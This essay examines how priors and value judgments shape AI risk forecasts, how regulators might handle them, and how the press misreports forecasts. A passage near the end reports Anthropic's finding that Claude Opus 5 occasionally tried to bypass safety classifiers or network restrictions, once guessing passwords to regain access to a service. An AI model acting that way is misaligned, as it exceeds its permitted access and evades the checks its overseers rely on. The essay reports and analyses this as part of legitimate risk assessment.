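Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without making a value judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not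 start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Simple arithmetic shows how the cost of mistakes sets the standard of proof. Let N be the cost of a needless precaution and M the cost of failing to take a necessary one. If the precaution works, it is worth taking when

probability of danger > N / (N + M)

The threshold probability of danger for taking a precaution is 10% if a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a needless precaution, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad.

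Richard Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people judge how bad each kind of mistake would be. He pointed out that one hypothesis may matter to many decisions, so no single standard of proof could suit them all. A forecast of when AI will be able to write dangerous malware might reach both a bank buying insurance and a government considering a ban. The forecaster cannot know how bad a mistake would be for each of them, and on Jeffrey's view does not need to.

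Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports 10%, and must have decided that they had checked it enough. This argument is not very convincing for a private degree of belief, which people can hold without accepting any hypothesis about it, but it is more convincing for the output of a large model. Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that climate modellers had spent decades deciding what to get right first, such as temperature before rainfall, and that these priorities had shaped the models' probabilities in ways nobody could now remove.

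AI forecasts have the same problem on a smaller scale. METR's tasks come mostly from software and research, so forecasts that use its time horizons rest on much better evidence about programming than about nursing. Cotra researched training efficiency the least, and it was the source of her largest error. Neither shows any sign of having wanted a particular answer, but each had to decide what to spend time on.

 

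Deciding what to study is different from raising an estimate to guard against underestimating a danger. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 4% but publishes 8% to be safe. An official who acts on risks above 5% then acts, although that threshold already allows for a missed danger being 19 times as bad as a needless precaution. The official doesn't know that both of them have adjusted for the same concern. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing what they believe, listing the priorities that shaped their model, and letting whoever must act judge how bad each kind of mistake would be.

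### Who the forecast is for

In a 1985 survey of ways to combine experts' probabilities, the statistician Simon French distinguished three situations that people often confuse. In the first, experts advise one decision-maker, who has her own prior and can treat their opinions as evidence. In the second, a group must decide something together, so its members need a probability, or at least an action, that they can all accept. In the third, which French called the textbook problem, experts write for readers they will never meet, who will use the numbers in decisions nobody has foreseen.

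Public AI forecasts rarely have a particular decision-maker who could supply the prior. Davidson, for example, could not have known who would use his 8% estimate, or for what. The most useful thing a forecaster can do in this situation is report the prior and the evidence separately, so that readers can substitute their own prior and still use the evidence.

A minister who uses such a forecast is a decision-maker taking expert advice, so she has to judge how much the forecaster's opinion tells her. Suppose she initially puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. She thinks a forecaster of this kind would announce a risk of at least 10% four times out of five if catastrophe were coming, and two times out of five if it were not. The announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise her estimate to about 2%. If she copies the 10% into a policy paper instead, she has adopted the forecaster's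 prior without deciding to.

### A forecaster who signs the number

In the simplest arrangement, whoever signed the forecast owns the prior. Readers know whom to question, and the forecaster has a reputation to protect. Lifland publishes his own medians next to his model's, so he cannot later claim the model's medians as his own. When titotal found mistakes in the *AI 2027* timelines model, the forecasters named on it responded and corrected several.

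But a signature does not make a number reliable. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. Some of today's forecasters have better records on short-range questions, but they are unelected, and a government that relies on one still owes the public the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor demand.

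A forecaster may also have an interest in the answer. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, though their evidence comes from benchmarks rather than forecasts. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's performance. Meta entered a Llama 4 model in a public ranking after specially tuning it, and the version it released was substantially different. Both cases show that outsiders may learn about a conflict of interest only after they have used the score.

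Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict, which makes a forecaster's interest harder to separate from their opinion. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Gordon Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep to that rate. An AI company that predicts transformative AI within three years may attract the money and staff to build it sooner.

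Independent forecasters are at a disadvantage because the AI companies have the best data. Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence on how far AI is speeding up AI research is in the companies' internal records of productivity and code changes. They want companies to monitor this in a standard format, and suggest a trusted consortium through which regulators or independent evaluators could see the data. Outsiders would then do the forecasting, though the companies would still control the measurements. Full independence is hard even for RAND, which used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft its own report.

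RAND also argues for independent validation. Sarma and colleagues say that a single team or person usually builds an influential forecasting model, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test alternative assumptions. They want several institutions to give AI forecasting models the kind of adversarial checking that climate and economic models get, so that the work doesn't depend on one funder. The history of *AI 2027* supports their argument, since it was a volunteer who noticed the mistake in its formula for research speedups.

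Validators can show that code does not calculate what its author intended, or that a growth rate was wrong. But if they think Carlsmith's 40% should have been 20%, they can only offer another opinion. Validation therefore makes it easier to hold a forecaster accountable for the model than for the prior.

### A panel and an impartial observer

A panel can own the prior, so that no one person's opinion decides it. The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed a careful way to do this, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). A facilitator gives the experts a summary of the evidence and trains them in expressing uncertainty. Each expert privately writes down a judgement, such as a median and a range. They then see one another's answers and discuss the differences. Finally, the group has to agree on a distribution. The experts can still disagree with each other, because the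 facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would reasonably believe after seeing their judgements and hearing the discussion.

Setting a prior through group discussion has advantages over averaging a survey. An expert who knows something the others missed can say so before the group settles on an answer, and readers can see from the record why the group gave more weight to one argument than another. Experts who still disagree with the group's answer don't have to pretend they were persuaded.

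The observer needs a way of weighing the experts, and somebody has to choose it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the final medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group. An observer who trusted both groups equally and took the ordinary average would believe about 10%. One who used the geometric mean of odds, as Bates did, would believe 1.7%. Both approaches seem rational and impartial, but an official with a threshold of 5% would act only on the first estimate. The mix of experts would also matter, since an observer who heard from 20 sceptics and two concerned experts might well lean towards the sceptics.

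SHELF works best where experts disagree less than they do about extinction and discussion can uncover why they disagree. A panel could plausibly agree on a distribution for next year's growth in training computation. For extinction, an agreed number could hide how far apart the experts are, which is the most important fact. It is also harder to hold anyone accountable for a panel's number, because each member can say that it was the observer's view and not their own.

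### Scenarios without probabilities

Some reports leave the prior to the decision-maker by describing several futures without saying how likely each is. More than 100 experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations guided the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026). A passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) describes how progress could level off near its present state, slow down, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically by 2030. The passage gives no probability for any of these, but it lists factors that could speed progress, such as record investment, and factors that could slow it, such as shortages of energy, data and chips.

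With so many governments involved, this may be the most they could all sign. It also allows for their different priors and different things to lose. Sarma and colleagues go further and recommend scenarios as the better way to use forecasts. They argue that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and should treat advanced AI the same way. They add that officials can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a particular policy would change it. They prefer conditional forecasts, which estimate how the outlook differs between policies.

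Officials cannot spend the same money on every scenario. The table lists three of the positions that Sarma and colleagues describe, with the policies they associate with each.

| View of AI progress | Advanced AI arrives | What it implies for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough, with small improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Urgent spending on safety, preparation for rapid change |
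| Some new methods are needed | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily and watch key indicators |
| Present methods will reach fundamental limits | 2050s or later | Focus on narrow AI, avoid the cost of preparing too much |

An official who reads this has to balance urgency against the risk of overspending, and any budget implies weights on the different views. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would save $50 billion if the first view is right and nothing otherwise. If money is all that matters, the programme is worth funding only if that view has a probability above 2%. An official who rejects it is acting as though the probability were lower, even if nobody wrote a number down.

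Unweighted lists can also suggest weights by accident. A reader with no other guidance may treat the four paths in the International AI Safety Report as equally likely, which gives dramatic acceleration 25%. If the authors had split "slow down" into "slow down a little" and "slow down a lot", the same reader would have given dramatic acceleration 20%. A scenario missing from the list will probably get no weight. Sarma and colleagues ask planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, but someone has to judge which scenarios are probable enough to count as plausible.

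Sarma and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: deciding in advance which observations would force a rethink. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A government that publishes such triggers tells people what would change its mind, even if it hasn't said what it believes, and people can hold it to account if a trigger is met and it does nothing. Triggers are less useful if progress is very fast, and Sarma and colleagues accept that the most important decisions may come before the evidence.

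### Agreeing on the prior before the data arrive

In Bayesian trials of medical devices, the company proposes a prior and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees to it before the trial begins. FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) explains why. Different priors or models can lead to different decisions from the same results, and changing either one partway through may ruin the trial's scientific validity. A company that could choose its prior after seeing the results could choose one that made its product look good.

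The latest version for medicines is FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). According to the Federal Register notice (2026), the draft fulfils a commitment the agency made when Congress renewed the fees that drug companies pay. Neither document is legally binding. Under the draft, a company should describe its prior in full, justify its assumptions, and set out all relevant evidence, including evidence that favours scepticism. If it borrows results from earlier studies, it should also list the sources it left out and explain why. It should plan to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors.

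The draft also recommends stating how many patients' worth of information the prior contains. If a trial will enrol 60 children and the prior is worth 90 adult patients, then 60% of the information in the final result comes from adults. The agency warns that adult data used at full strength would often pass the usual test before any child enrolled, and might outweigh the children's results whatever they were. Agreeing on a prior therefore also means agreeing on how easily new data can change the conclusion.

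One method in the draft handles this by mixing two priors. Suppose the company and the agency give 70% weight to a prior based on data from adults and 30% to a vague one. Bayes' rule then changes the weights according to how well each prior predicted the children's results.

| Probability of the children's results under the adult prior, compared with the vague prior | Weight on the adult prior after the trial |
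|---|---|
| Three times as high | 88% |
| The same | 70% |
| A fifth as high | 32% |

AI forecasters could borrow this technique. Suppose one forecaster expects time horizons to double every four months and another expects them to double every eight, and a government gives their models equal weight in January. Under the first model, horizons grow eightfold in a year, and under the second they nearly triple. If the growth observed by the following January is six times as probable under the first model as under the second, the first model's weight rises to 86%. Everyone would have agreed on the rule in advance, so neither forecaster could reinterpret the result afterwards.

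The FDA also separates belief from the standard of proof, much as Jeffrey wanted. A typical test for success is

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the true size of the benefit, a is the smallest benefit that counts, and c is how sure the agency needs to be. The prior helps determine the probability on the left. Choosing c is the judgement Rudner described. If the posterior probability that a drug works is 98%, there is a 2% chance that it doesn't, and the draft says that whether 2% is small enough depends on the context. The draft also allows the test to reflect the harm of approving a useless drug and of refusing a useful one. The company and the agency discuss the prior and c in advance but write them down separately, so a critic can accept one and dispute the other.

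The main objection is that the public bears the consequences of an agreement between two other parties. The 2010 guidance provides a partial check by warning companies that an outside advisory panel may still question a prior the agency has accepted. An AI regulator would be at a greater disadvantage, because AI companies know much more about their systems than any government does.

The procedure also depends on conditions that are missing for AI catastrophe. The FDA can refuse a product, and it knows that a trial will soon produce data. In its 2010 guidance, the FDA says that priors based on earlier trials cause less controversy than priors based mainly on personal opinion, and nearly every prior about AI extinction is based mainly on personal opinion. The procedure fits capability forecasts better because data on capabilities do arrive.

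### What AI rules ask companies to disclose

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires something close to a capability forecast. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to companies with the most advanced models. Each company sorts serious risks into tiers and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and the company must give justifications for them, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

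A prior is an underlying assumption, so a company that takes the wording seriously would include it. But a company that wrote "12 to 24 months, assuming that present trends continue" could plausibly claim to have complied, although nobody could tell how likely it thought the range was or which trend it meant. METR (2025) has published a template for these documents, drawn mainly from the Code, with a section for the timelines. The company also defines the tiers, so it decides what to forecast as well as making the forecast.

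In French's terms, this is advice to a known decision-maker, the Commission's AI Office. The public may see little of it, since the Code preserves commercial confidentiality. The Code also says that the office will understand information about future developments to be subject to change. That is reasonable for a forecast, but it makes the company less accountable for what it predicts. A company that updates its framework must record how, why and when it did so, which would let the office follow a changing estimate.

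Checking the estimates takes staff. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of this chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for monitoring frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the office, and they asked for a foresight unit. Such a unit could also score the companies' estimates, since within a few years it will be clear whether each company has a model in the higher tier.

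CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where companies that have signed the Code discussed combining their forecasts into an industry view. Pooling could protect trade secrets and reduce the effect of one company's odd prior. But Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies and forecasters share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. An average is also the wrong measure for a regulator who wants to know when the first dangerous model will appear. If three companies each have an independent 30% chance of reaching a tier within a year, the average is 30%, but the chance that at least one reaches it is about 66%.

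California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must summarise their assessments when they release a new model. New York modelled much of the final text of its RAISE Act on the California law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It puts no number on "material", so each company decides how probable such an incident must be before it counts. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A low estimate that depended on an unusual prior would be hard to challenge under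 that test, especially if the company had never written the prior down.

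## Explaining priors and uncertainty to non-specialists

A published assumption is useful only to people who can understand it. Journalists have misread AI forecasts even when the forecasters disclosed a great deal, and officials often learn about forecasts from the press. Readers can easily compare the coverage with what the forecasters wrote in two cases from 2026.

### One forecast, three dates

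In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed mistakes in press coverage of its forecasts. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the group was confident a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027. *AI 2027* had stressed the group's uncertainty several times, but the year was in the title. The group has since added a paragraph to the foreword explaining that it was never confident about 2027.

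Some newspapers also compared two different kinds of date. The Washington Post compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median from Daniel Kokotajlo. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median for AGI moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Starting from 2027 adds a year to that change. The Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with the date the new model gives when every input is at its median. The group admitted that this mistake was hard to avoid, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

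All four papers also credited Kokotajlo with a date that came from Eli Lifland's inputs, the default on the model's website. A note in the top left corner identified the inputs as Lifland's. The group changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs, which will help more than the note did because many visitors look only at the date.

The most likely date, the median and the mean differ because forecasts of arrival times are usually lopsided. A milestone cannot arrive before today, but it could be delayed for decades. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster thinks the wait for some milestone has a median of five years and follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the wait has a bell-shaped distribution. If σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm, then

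most likely wait = median × e^(−σ²)

mean wait = median × e^(σ²/2)

The table uses σ = 1.

| Summary | Wait | Date | Chance that the milestone has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1.8 years | Late 2027 | 16% |
| Median | 5 years | Start of 2031 | 50% |
| Mean | 8.2 years | Spring 2034 | 69% |

All three dates correctly summarize the same opinion, but switching from the first to the second looks like a delay of three years. The most likely date is also the easiest to mistake for a confident prediction. In this example, 2027 is the most likely year but has only a 13% chance, and 2028 is almost as likely.

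If the forecaster becomes less sure and raises σ to 1.2 without changing the median, the most likely wait falls to 1.2 years and the mean rises to 10.3. One headline could then report that AI is coming sooner and another that it is coming later, although the forecaster has only become more uncertain. The median is the safest of the three to publish. It also stays finite if the forecaster gives the milestone some chance of never arriving, as long as that chance is below 50%, whereas the mean becomes infinite.

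The date a model gives when run with median inputs can differ from all of these. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, so a run with median inputs gives four. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median total is seven. This is because a single six-year stage brings the total to at least seven years, and it is more likely than not that at least one stage will take that long. A website that shows a single run with median inputs can therefore mislead people who expect a median, even if the label is accurate.

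Kokotajlo and Lifland addressed the comparison problem by publishing a history of one summary, their median date for AGI. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The first two dates are guesses based on the probability he gave for 2040. Seeing this history makes it hard to describe his change to a median of December 2030 as a collapse of his views.

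### How the deadline moved

In September 2026 several publications combined Hubinger's estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans with the deadline from Coxon's post, which he was answering. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which means by September 2036. Coxon's post said "by the end of the decade" and gave no probability. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* kept the two statements separate.

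The body of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the right deadline, but the summary at the top gives a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade" and attributes the estimate to more than one researcher. The subheading of Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade"* combines Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's number. In The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), the subheading says "within the decade", which could mean this decade or the next ten years, and the text says "within the next decade". The Irish Times went furthest, reporting a more than 10% chance that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030, and crediting the forecast to a "whistleblower".

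The earlier deadline makes the claim much stronger. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the middle of 2030, and a 10% chance by the middle of 2030 would mean about a 25% chance over ten years. The gap is probably even larger for the risk Hubinger meant. He worries about superintelligence, which does not exist yet, so the early years should carry less of the risk.

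The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, also dropped "more than", which turns a lower bound into an estimate. The article's summary line added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in Hubinger's estimate. The Irish Times column also treated the lower bound as an estimate when it put the odds of humans still existing in 2030 at "almost 90 per cent".

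Most of these mistakes are in headlines, subheadings and summaries, which are often all that people read. Forecasters cannot control these, but they can write sentences that are harder to distort. "By September 2036" is less likely to be misreported as 2030 than "within the next decade". "Between 10% and 20%", if that is what the forecaster believes, has no "at least" or "up to" for an editor to drop.

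### Words, numbers and charts

Psychologists have tested many ways of describing uncertainty, mostly with subjects other than AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed scale of terms in its reports, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from the reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and asked what probability each term was intended to convey. Some participants could look up the scale in a table, as readers of the reports can, while others saw the numerical range next to each term.

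When people had only the IPCC's table of definitions to help them, they tended to interpret its terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very unlikely" as more probable and "very likely" as less probable. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their answers closer to the IPCC's scale and helped them tell the terms apart. The pattern was similar across 17 languages. Giving the number in the sentence is therefore much better than defining the term only in a glossary at the back of an AI report.

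In addition, Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, found that people took the same verbal probability to mean a higher chance when the outcome was more severe. Both effects should make readers overestimate a small risk of catastrophe that a report describes only in words.

Experts also misunderstand each other's words for probability. After the AI Futures Project published its list of press errors, a commenter recommended "words of estimative probability", a phrase from a 1964 essay by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent. In 1951 Kent's office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Kent had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

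Forecasters may worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a bare figure, such as the number of unemployed people. Others saw the figure with a numerical range, or with a sentence warning that it might be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words. For a forecaster, this favours "between 2028 and 2036" over "this estimate is highly uncertain". But the experiments concerned present facts measured by official statisticians, and readers may be less forgiving of a range based on somebody's opinion than of one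 based on sampling.

Research on weather forecasts is more directly relevant. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) had people decide whether to pay for salting roads before a possible frost. Those who saw the probability of freezing as well as the expected temperature made better decisions. They also kept more of their trust in forecasts that proved wrong, presumably because the probability had prepared them for errors. AI forecasters are likely to need this protection against losing trust, since their median dates will often be wrong by years. But the participants made the same kind of decision repeatedly and saw the results, which nobody can do with AGI.

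The format of a number also matters. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students 15 problems that required Bayes' rule. The students used the rule correctly in 16% of answers when the information came as percentages, and in 46% when the same information came as counts of people or events. Counts work well because the prior is already built into them. Suppose that 1% of systems are dangerous, and that a test gives a warning for 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. Most people find it hard to say how likely a system is to be dangerous after a warning. In counts, 10 of 1,000 systems are dangerous and 8 of those get a warning, as do 198 of the 990 safe ones. So 8 of the 206 systems with a warning, or about 4%, are dangerous.

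Later experiments found the same advantage but much lower success rates. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) combined results from 35 articles in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*. On average, 4% of people solved the problems when given probabilities and 24% when given counts. Counts are worth using, but about three quarters of readers would still get the answer wrong, so an author should do the calculation for them. Counts are also harder to use in forecasts of extinction, because there is no set of cases to count. "In 10 of 1,000 worlds like ours" only restates 1%, and some readers may mistake it for data. The Forecasting Research Institute's "1 in X" survey showed that the format can also change the answers people give.

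Quantile dot plots let readers find a probability by counting dots. The designer draws, say, 20 dots along a time axis, each representing a 5% chance. For the lognormal example above, four dots would fall before 2028, six more before 2031, and three after 2040. A reader who wants the chance of arrival before 2031 counts ten dots out of 20 and doesn't need to judge the area under a curve. The measured gain in consistency is modest. Matthew Kay and colleagues (2016), who introduced the charts in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, found that people's probability estimates varied about 1.15 times as much with ordinary density curves as with dot plots.

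In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested whether charts of uncertainty lead to better decisions. Participants earned money by choosing when to leave for a bus. Those who used quantile dotplots with 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than those who saw no information about uncertainty. Curves showing the cumulative chance of arrival did nearly as well. But in *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People* (1987), Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan compared nine kinds of display and found that a cumulative curve alone badly misled some people about the mean. They recommended putting it above a density curve, with the mean clearly marked on both. AI forecasters could mark the median in the same way, so that readers don't mistake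 the peak of the density curve for it.

### Why Bernanke wanted to drop the fan chart

In the 1990s the Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which surround a central path with shaded bands that widen over time. The Bank meant the whole fan to contain the outcome 90% of the time. Its interest-rate committee set the fan's width and lean using both past forecasting errors and its own judgement.

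In his review *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, advised the Bank to drop the charts. He thought they had weak foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not explain more directly, and attracted little public attention. He recommended publishing selected alternative scenarios next to the central forecast, to show what the Bank expected under different assumptions and how it might respond.

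Bernanke based this advice on a review of how the Bank worked, not on an experiment comparing charts. It doesn't contradict the evidence for dot plots, because readers can count the dots but have nothing to count in a fan chart. His stronger point, that a chart of total uncertainty doesn't show which assumption produces it, applies to dot plots too. Two forecasters could publish the same fan chart for the arrival of AGI even if one is unsure how fast computing power will grow and the other is unsure whether present methods can work at all. In a scenario, the forecaster states the assumption and shows how changing it would change the forecast.

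Harford describes a forecast that could have been exactly right and still useless. Planners at a large mainframe maker carefully predicted world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but did not think seriously about whether people would meet it by buying mainframes or laptops. They needed a second scenario; a range around their number would not have helped. An author should give a probability for the main forecast, because readers tend to put their own weights on scenarios without one, and then give one alternative, with the assumption behind it and the name of someone who holds it.

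### What nobody seems to have tested

Few experiments have looked at how the public responds to statements about the future of AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described its present harms, and others described its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. People worried more about present harms throughout. The headlines made claims about danger without stating probabilities, so the experiments did not measure how people react to a probability or to the reasons behind it.

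*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, a survey experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, tested how American adults respond to AI forecasts. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, and a fourth read no forecast. The forecasts made people a little more anxious about losing jobs to AI but did little to change their support for policies such as retraining workers. If a 34-year difference in the date has so little effect on policy views, a footnote about the prior is unlikely to have much more, though officials who set budgets may react differently from survey respondents.

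In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how officials respond to evidence about development aid. They asked people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops how well certain programmes worked, showed them new results, and asked again. Policymakers responded more to good news than to bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. An official who misreads a forecast in this way would give too much weight to an encouraging result from a small study.

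Some of this research does involve priors. Vivalt and Coville measured people's existing priors, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave people a prior to calculate with. But the prior in a textbook problem is a known frequency, which nobody has reason to dispute. None of these experiments tested what happens when an author tells readers that a number depends on the author's opinion and that a reasonable person could hold another. Disclosure might help readers judge the forecast. It might also lead them to dismiss all of it, including the parts that rest on good data, or to trust it more because the author seems honest.

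A forecasting organisation could run an inexpensive experiment to test whether disclosing a prior helps readers understand a forecast. All readers would see the same forecast. One group would see nothing else, a second would also see a statement of the prior, and a third would see that statement and the result under a different prior. The organisation would then ask readers which judgement mattered most, who made it, and how the forecast date would change if it were wrong. About 390 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in correct answers. The organisation should also ask how much readers trust the forecast, though a fall in trust would not necessarily be bad, because some forecasts are trusted more than they deserve.

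### "Very low" and "low"

AI companies often describe their most serious risks in words. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on tests and risks, with each new model, and occasionally publishes risk reports that cover all its models. In these documents, "alignment risk" means the risk that a model causes harm by acting against people's intentions.

| Date in 2026 | Rating | What Anthropic was rating |
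|---|---|---|
| February | "Very low but not negligible" | Overall risk in a report focused on Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July | "Very low", but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview | Significantly harmful outcomes that its models' misaligned actions substantially enable |
| September | "Low" | Catastrophic harm from misalignment |

The first rating comes from Anthropic's February report, the second from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the third from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The September card refers to the August risk report for its rating. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating rose from "very low" in that report.

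A reader can infer that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not by how much. The change might have been from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from just under some boundary to just over it. If the words have fixed meanings, the rise may be larger than it looks, because a catastrophe received the higher rating even though it is more extreme than a "significantly harmful" outcome and should therefore be less likely. Neither statement specifies a time period, and a risk that is very low over a month may be considerable over ten years.

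The words may not have fixed meanings. In June, the summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 put the overall alignment risk at "low", and Anthropic wrote that this "remains" its assessment. In July, Anthropic described that card's assessment as "very low". Since Anthropic described the same assessment both ways, the change between July and September may not reflect a trend.

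The reason for the rating change is also unclear. The August report covered February to July, which overlaps with the period when Anthropic was still using "very low". Anthropic could have changed the rating because of new evidence, a different definition of the harm, or a change of mind about old evidence. The blog post gives a clear cause for the change in another rating. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that one of its safeguards had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. From that explanation, readers can tell that the earlier rating was too low when Anthropic gave it, and that the danger did not suddenly grow in August.

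In the July card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service improperly, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In one case, an early version was logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not think that occasional actions of this kind, in pursuit of a user's task, reflected significant risk. That may well be right, but a count of incidents cannot establish it, because concluding that the risk is "very low" also requires a view of how likely such a model is to cause serious harm in the first place.

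Anthropic comes close to naming this prior. In the section on new evidence, it writes that its "background expectations are largely unchanged" from two earlier documents. This separates the expectations from the evidence, as a prior should be, but readers must look elsewhere to find out what they are. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more direct about how much the prior matters. It holds that present assessments aren't critical because models at the level of Claude Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe "on priors". If that is the real reason for a low rating, good test results add little support, and the rating will become unreliable as soon as models are capable enough to make the prior wrong. This vocabulary can also confuse readers, some of whom discussed in the comments whether the sentence contained a typing error.

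Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) splits its argument into claims, one of which is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that pervades its behaviour without Anthropic noticing. Four lines of reasoning support this claim. Experience with earlier models, which is a reference class, and the alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training each suggest it is "somewhat unlikely".

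Someone who reads only those headings cannot check the conclusion "very unlikely", because it depends on how much the four lines overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each line alone would move a person from even odds to its stated probability. Multiplying the odds gives a probability of about 2% if the lines are independent, but the answer is closer to 20% if they all reflect the same underlying facts.

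Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is consistent with the ratings because it covers systems that may exist within ten years, while the ratings cover models that Anthropic already has. Gamereactor noted that he linked to the August report himself. But a member of the public who read "low" in one place and "10%" in another could reasonably think that somebody at the company was hiding something.

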